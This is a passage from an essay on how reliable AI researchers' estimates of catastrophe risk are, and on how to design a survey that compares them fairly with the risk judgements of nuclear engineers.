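One reason may be that the resolved questions mostly ask what AI can do, while extinction also depends on whether people keep control of it. Beliefs about the two can change separately. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity counts as an 8, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their average expectation for AI in 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, closing about half the gap with experts. Yet the superforecasters were more optimistic about AI's overall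 effect on the United States, which 70 percent of them expected to be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts.

The time spans also differ greatly, since the end of the century is about 27,000 days away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

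Rare disasters create a further problem, because anyone who always predicts that there will be no disaster has an excellent record until the first one. In the tournament, an algorithm that predicted no change did well partly for this reason.

Even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle which group was right about extinction. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of extinction at 3 percent and the superforecasters at 0.38 percent, which means they put the chance of survival at 97 percent and 99.62 percent. The survival estimates differ by a factor of only 1.03, so if humanity survives, an observer who began with even odds on which group was right would end at 50.7 percent for the superforecasters. By contrast, an airline that had underestimated a part's failure rate eightfold would find out from how often the part needed repair.

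Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list among the field's basic weaknesses the lack of resolved forecasts that could be used to check calibration. Language models drafted most of that report for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed and checked it. One way round the problem is to look for an earlier event that would give evidence about the later one, as a component test does for a reactor. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this with 22 people. Some put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the others put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds.

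### Are AI researchers experts on AI catastrophe?

People learn to give accurate probabilities when they make many similar predictions and soon discover how each turned out. Weather forecasters, for example, find out the next day. AI researchers quickly learn whether a training method improves a model, but they get no feedback on their predictions about human extinction.

Much of what determines the risk also lies outside AI researchers' training. Whether a dangerous system leads to catastrophe depends on governments, armies and company boards, and a specialist in image recognition may know no more about those than a layperson does. Severin Field's survey found that many AI researchers haven't studied the technical arguments about the risk either. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions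 about it.

AI researchers know how the systems are made and how far anyone can predict what they will do. One respondent to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues complained that the field lacks "a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI." The respondent is qualified to make that judgment, just as a structural engineer who can't predict earthquakes can still tell you that nobody has tested a building. AI researchers are experts on some of the failures that could contribute to a catastrophe, but their 5 or 10 percent is a guess about the probability of the catastrophe itself.

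### What an untested number is worth

One response is to give AI researchers' estimates less weight than an engineer's. Engineers calculate an aircraft part's failure rate from test results and flight hours, but a researcher's survey answer may reflect a mood and could be wrong by a factor of ten or ten thousand. Katja Grace accepts much of this, writing in AI Impacts' account of its methods that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommending that they be treated as rough estimates.

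But giving a 10 percent estimate less weight doesn't bring the risk down to zero. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the researchers are right and a 90 percent chance that their figure is worthless, in which case she would put the risk at one in a million. Her overall estimate is then about 1 percent, more than 3,000 times the limit that Arthur Compton set for igniting the atmosphere. To get down to his limit, she would have to be 99.998 percent sure that the researchers' figure was worthless. Untested estimates can also be far too low, as NASA's managers showed. And Grace argues that governments can't avoid guessing by ignoring the researchers' guesses, because rushing or regulating a technology is already a bet on some view of its future.

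The other response is that the missing failure model is the main cause for concern. An engineer who told a nuclear regulator that nobody could draw a plant's fault tree would not get a licence, however low their own estimate of the risk. On this view, the accuracy of the 10 percent figure hardly matters, because the people who make AI systems can't show that the risk is small.

However, the lack of a tested failure model does not show that a technology is dangerous, since every technology lacks one at first. Nanotechnologists said that the research on health risks hadn't been done, and no catastrophe followed. If a missing fault tree were reason enough to stop, nobody could have flown the first aircraft or collected the records that make today's fault trees possible.

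This is a good objection to demanding a complete fault tree for every invention, but it works best where early failures are small. The first aircraft could kill their pilots and a few bystanders, but other people could study the wreckage and improve the design. AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way, as long as the large ones resemble them. If the worst failure is of a new kind, as the flood was for the reactor, the record of small failures could look reassuring until it happens. The second response is therefore more persuasive about how cautious to be with AI, although the first is right that a survey percentage and an engineer's failure rate are different kinds of evidence.

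## How to build a survey that makes the comparison fairly

No survey yet seems to have asked AI researchers and engineers in an established field the same questions about risk. Researchers who study specialists' views usually compare them with the public's. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares 524 AI researchers with American adults. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues had 119 AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rate the same imagined AI developments. *Radiation risk perception* compares 332 radiation experts with 1,020 lay people. Such surveys can show how far specialists differ from outsiders, but not whether one profession worries more than another.

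O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) came closest to a fair comparison in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, apparently without meaning to. In spring 2021 they surveyed 425 students who had just finished an AI course in Georgia Tech's online master's programmes, most of whom already had technical jobs. About 12 percent worked directly in AI and 18 percent in science or engineering outside computing, so roughly 50 AI workers and 77 other technical people answered the same questions.

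The article doesn't report those two groups separately, and comparing them would be a poor test anyway, because the outside engineers had all chosen to study AI. The questions also differed by technology. Respondents said whether the benefits of nuclear power, coal plants, vaccines, genetically modified food and synthetic biology outweighed the risks, but for AI they said whether they expected to benefit from it and supported its use.

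### Inviting the same kinds of people

Where a survey gets its names can affect its results. *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* (Bisconti, 2021) describes two 1987 surveys that asked the same question about the safety of nuclear plants. One team surveyed scientists from a professional directory, and Scientific American surveyed its subscribers. Seventy-two percent of the directory's scientists rated safety high, compared with 65 percent of the magazine's scientists and 69 percent of its engineers. The two groups of scientists therefore differed by 7 points, while the magazine's scientists and engineers differed by 4. With samples of a few hundred, the 7-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the 4-point gap is not.

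The simplest way to get equivalent lists is to invite recent authors at the leading venues in both fields, as ESPAI does for AI, but the two lists will still contain different mixes of jobs. *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (Sjöberg, 1992) divides experts into protectors, who tend to warn people about risks, and promoters, who often worry about the cost of reducing them too drastically. If the AI list is full of alignment researchers and the nuclear list has few safety analysts, the survey will partly compare protectors with promoters. The team should therefore ask respondents whether they design systems, check their safety or do research without a particular product in mind, and weight the answers so that each kind of work counts equally in both fields. It should do the same for years of experience, type of employer and country.

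Both groups should get the same invitation, describing a survey about "the future of technology", from a sender with no stake in either field. A nuclear society's logo, for example, would mean something to only one group. The mailing by Jenkins-Smith and colleagues is a good model. They sent a letter in advance, then the questionnaire, then a second copy after three weeks to anyone who hadn't replied, and a summary of the results to those who wanted one. Both groups should also get the same payment, and both surveys should open on the same day, since a reactor accident or a major AI incident between them could ruin the comparison.

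### Everyone rates both technologies

Suppose each respondent gives the chance that a technology causes a single disaster killing at least 10,000 people in the next 30 years. The threshold has to be this low because many nuclear engineers would answer zero if asked about extinction from nuclear power. Here are some invented medians:

| | Estimate for AI | Estimate for nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
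| AI researchers | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear engineers | 2% | 1% |

The usual comparison uses only each group's rating of its own technology, which gives 8 percent for AI researchers and 1 percent for nuclear engineers. When each group also rates the other's technology, AI researchers put nuclear power at 4 percent and nuclear engineers put AI at 2 percent. Both groups therefore consider AI twice as dangerous as nuclear power, and AI researchers give figures four times as high for both technologies. Together, these two differences account for the whole eightfold gap, so AI researchers appear to give high numbers whatever the technology.

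If the AI researchers put nuclear power at 1 percent instead of 4 and every other answer stayed the same, the headline comparison would still be 8 against 1. But the two professions would agree about reactors, while their estimates for AI would differ by a factor of four. That would suggest that something about their own field alarms the AI researchers.

The original table has a second explanation. Suppose an impartial judge would put the risk from AI at 2 percent and the risk from nuclear power at 4 percent. If AI researchers quadruple the figure for their own technology and nuclear engineers divide theirs by four, the table contains the same four numbers. In that case, neither group uses high numbers in general. Each misjudges only its own field, and nuclear power is the more dangerous of the two.

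A survey can separate these explanations by including technologies that neither group works on. Suppose nuclear engineers put the risk from large dams at 0.5 percent. If AI researchers give high numbers for every technology, they should put it at about 2 percent. If they are alarmed only about AI, they should also say about 0.5 percent. Several such technologies would be better than one, because nuclear engineers may know a lot about dams.

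Nuclear specialists don't seem to rate every risk as low. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a Swedish study in which experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated all the hazards of nuclear technology as low, but rated the risk from radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap*, most radiation experts see more risk than the public in both radon and medical X-rays. The low ratings for nuclear technology could reflect complacency about the industry, or the experts could be right about which sources of radiation do the most harm.

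People who work in a nuclear plant may see its risks differently from other groups. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1991) surveyed 236 employees at two Swedish nuclear power plants, who judged the radiation risks of their jobs to be about average compared with other risks. A survey that asked them to rate only radiation would not have shown how it compared with other risks.

The survey should include technologies at different stages of development. Each group could rate something its field already uses, such as a standard reactor or a spam filter, and something nobody has built yet, such as a commercial fusion plant or an AI system that can do every human job. If nuclear engineers also give much higher risk estimates for the unbuilt design, then part of AI researchers' apparent alarm is a normal effect of judging technology that doesn't exist yet.

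All this makes the questionnaire long. Brauner and colleagues kept theirs shorter by giving each person a random 15 of their 71 scenarios. In this survey, everyone would rate AI, nuclear power and a random few of the others. The order would also be random, so that respondents don't always start with their own field.

The survey can still ask both groups about extinction, near the end. Nuclear engineers' estimates of extinction risk *from AI* would be better evidence of whether AI researchers are unusual than anything nuclear engineers could say about reactors.

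### Identical hazards as a ruler

The estimates above are percentages, which in principle mean the same thing to everyone, but one person's worry rating of 5 out of 7 may be another's 3.

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of situations that every respondent rates on the same scale they use for their own situation. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues made the method well known in 2004 with a comparison of China and Mexico. Chinese respondents had rated their own say in government higher than Mexicans did, although Mexico held competitive elections. When both groups rated the same fictional citizens, the Chinese respondents gave higher ratings there too, and adjusting for this difference reversed the ranking.

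For engineers, the vignettes could describe a dam above a town of 5,000 people. In the mild version, inspectors put the chance of collapse at 1 in 10,000 a year, and in the severe version at 1 in 100. Suppose the typical answers, from 1 ("not at all worried") to 7 ("extremely worried"), were these:

| | Mild dam | Own technology | Severe dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Nuclear engineers | 2 | 3 | 4 |

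AI researchers rate their own technology 2 points higher than nuclear engineers rate theirs, but they also rate both dams 2 points higher. Each group puts its technology between the same two dams, so on this evidence the groups are about equally worried. If AI researchers had given the dams 2 and 4 and still given AI a 5, the difference would be real, because they would be placing AI above a dam that nuclear engineers consider worse than a reactor.

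The method assumes that respondents use the scale the same way for the dams as for their own work, and that they all picture the same dam. The second assumption could fail if an engineer accepts an inspector's estimate of 1 in 10,000 while an AI researcher questions how anyone could know. The vignettes should therefore come from neither field and leave little for respondents to fill in. Vignettes also can't correct a percentage that is a wild guess, so the survey still needs the two-by-two table.

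### Do the questions mean the same thing?

Even the word "risk" can be ambiguous, because it can mean the hazard itself or the danger that remains once people manage it. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1997), in *Physical and Managed Risk of Nuclear Waste*, asked Swedes how long nuclear waste stays dangerous and how deep it should be buried. For high-level waste, which is mostly used fuel, nuclear experts said about 20,000 years, compared with about 2,000 for the public and 500 for politicians. Yet the experts wanted the shallowest repository, and they trusted people more to contain the waste.

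A single question about the risk of nuclear waste could make experts look more or less worried than the public, depending on whether they were thinking of the material itself or how it is managed. The same could easily happen with AI if one researcher imagines a powerful system with no safeguards and another assumes a competent company and a watchful regulator. The survey should therefore ask about both inherent risk, before precautions, and residual risk, after them.

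The phrase "size of risk" is also ambiguous. When Sjöberg had 157 people rate 43 risks, their ratings of a risk's size correlated almost perfectly with how probable they thought it was (0.97) and hardly at all with how bad its consequences would be (−0.07). Their demands for reducing the risk did correlate with the consequences (0.81). A reliability engineer, who learns to multiply likelihood by severity, might rate size quite differently. Asking about probability and severity separately avoids this problem. The question should also say who is at risk, because in another of Sjöberg's experiments people rated risks to themselves far lower than risks to others.

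Before the main survey, researchers can interview perhaps twenty people from each field and ask them to explain each question in their own words. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues held focus groups with environmentalists and business people before writing their questionnaire, so that it would cover what both sides argued about.

The team can use the main survey to check whether the professions read a question the same way, by randomly assigning two wordings of it within each profession. If the change in wording shifts AI researchers' answers by 5 points but doesn't shift nuclear engineers' answers, the two groups are probably reading the question differently.

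For attitudes measured with several items, such as caution, there is a formal test called measurement invariance, which has three stages:

1. The same items belong together in both groups. If four statements measure caution among AI researchers, they should do so among nuclear engineers.
2. Each item is equally strongly related to caution in both groups. Statisticians call these strengths loadings.
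3. Equally cautious people from the two groups give the same answer to each item on average.

The groups' averages can be compared fairly only if the survey items pass all three stages. A nuclear engineer may agree with "I always double-check my work" because the plant's procedures require it, even if the engineer is careless by temperament. That item could pass the first two stages but fail the third, and it would make nuclear engineers as a group look more cautious than they are.

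O'Shaughnessy and colleagues report similar loadings for their technology workers and the public, which covers the second stage. They also found that general caution was more closely tied to suspicion of technology among the public than among the workers, but this difference mostly disappeared when they excluded people who failed attention checks. Some apparent differences in meaning may therefore just come from one group reading less carefully.

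### Measuring appetite for risk separately

The survey needs a separate measure of risk attitude to find out whether AI researchers accept more danger than other engineers. The standard measure is the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT). In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) asked people how likely they were to do risky things in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life.

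In *On Measuring Engineering Risk Attitudes* (2013), Van Bossuyt, Dong and colleagues wrote that engineers' attitudes to risk "remain unknown and are not measured". To measure them, they developed E-DOSPERT, an engineering version of the DOSPERT scale that covers five areas of engineering risk, including professional ethics and working procedures. Engineers' attitudes were not consistent from one area to another, so it may be wrong to describe any engineer as generally cautious. For example, an engineer who refuses to skip a test might happily approve an unfamiliar design.

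The engineering scale suits this comparison better than questions about skiing, but its items may fit people who make physical products better than people who train models, so it would have to pass the invariance test first. The original DOSPERT has 40 items, according to UBC Sauder's *Domain Specific Risk Attitude (DoSpeRT)*. That is a lot to add to an already long questionnaire, so a short form would be more realistic.

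O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured risk aversion with only four items, adapted from a 2010 scale by Sharma about risks in everyday life. On a standardised scale where higher scores mean more risk aversion, the technology workers averaged −0.24 and the 3,524 American adults 0.03. The gap of 0.27 is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen technology worker would be less risk-averse than a randomly chosen adult about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

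The workers were also younger, and about 80 percent were men, compared with half of the public sample. Either difference might explain the gap. Among the public, more risk-averse people were, if anything, slightly more supportive of AI, so general caution doesn't necessarily imply suspicion of it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about personal values before mentioning AI, so that thoughts about AI couldn't influence the answers, and a survey of two professions should do the same.

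Brauner and colleagues took a less direct approach, measuring how strongly people's overall judgement of each AI scenario followed its perceived risk and its perceived benefit. The public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it a third as much. Applying this method to nuclear engineers and AI researchers would show how much weight each group gives risk relative to benefit, without asking people to rate their own willingness to take risks.

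It may be most useful to ask respondents, more bluntly, at what probability of the disaster they would stop working on the technology. A researcher who estimates 8 percent and would stop at 20 percent accepts a lot of risk. Another who also estimates 8 percent but thinks anyone should stop at 1 percent is working despite a risk they consider unacceptable, and may be staying for the reasons Neel Nanda gave.

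### How many people to ask

Suppose the survey finds that 51 percent of AI researchers put extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, as in ESPAI's newest round, and the true share among nuclear engineers is 40 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a gap, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none, the team needs this many answers from each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

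The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. With shares of 0.51 and 0.40, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.0121, or about 320. Smaller gaps need far more people:

| Shares to tell apart | Answers per group | Invitations per group at a 10% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 31% | 90 | 900 |
| 51% and 40% | 320 | 3,200 |
| 51% and 46% | 1,560 | 15,600 |

The last row would require most of the authors AI Impacts invited for its 2024 round, and nuclear engineering may not have that many recent authors at its leading venues. Comparing designers with designers and safety staff with safety staff would take 320 answers from each of the four groups. The Georgia Tech sample, with 50 AI workers and 77 other technical people, could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 25 points.

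The two-by-two table needs a different sample-size calculation because it compares each person's estimate for AI with the same person's estimate for nuclear power. The sample needed to detect an effect of a given size changes by a factor of 2(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two estimates. If those estimates were unrelated, the extra noise would double the sample needed. But people who give high numbers for one hazard tend to give them for others, as in the forecasting tournament. At a correlation of 0.5 the survey needs no extra people, and at 0.7 it needs 40 percent fewer.

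This arithmetic doesn't protect against nonresponse bias, so it would be better to invite 640 people and follow up until half of them reply than to invite 3,200 and accept replies from a tenth. It would also help to guarantee anonymity, since an engineer at a nuclear plant may have more to lose by admitting doubts than a university AI researcher does.

### What would remain unknown

Even a perfect version of this survey couldn't measure the true risk of either technology. If both professions put the chance of an AI disaster at 8 percent, they could both be wrong, especially since most of the nuclear engineers would be repeating what they had read in the news.

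The survey also couldn't distinguish alarm from knowledge. Suppose AI researchers agree with nuclear engineers about the risks of dams, pesticides and reactors, but rate the risk from AI four times as high. They might be frightened by their own field, or they might know something about it that nuclear engineers don't. Asking people how much they know wouldn't help much, because the people who know most about AI are nearly all AI researchers.

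The survey also couldn't show when the difference began. Sjöberg reports a study of Swedish school students aged 18 and 19 in which those on science and technology courses were already much less concerned about nuclear technology than their classmates, though they had no expert knowledge yet. The gap was larger than the one between boys and girls. To learn whether a career in AI or nuclear engineering changes people's estimates, researchers would have to question students before they choose a field and again about ten years later. By then, the AI they were asked about at school would probably be obsolete.
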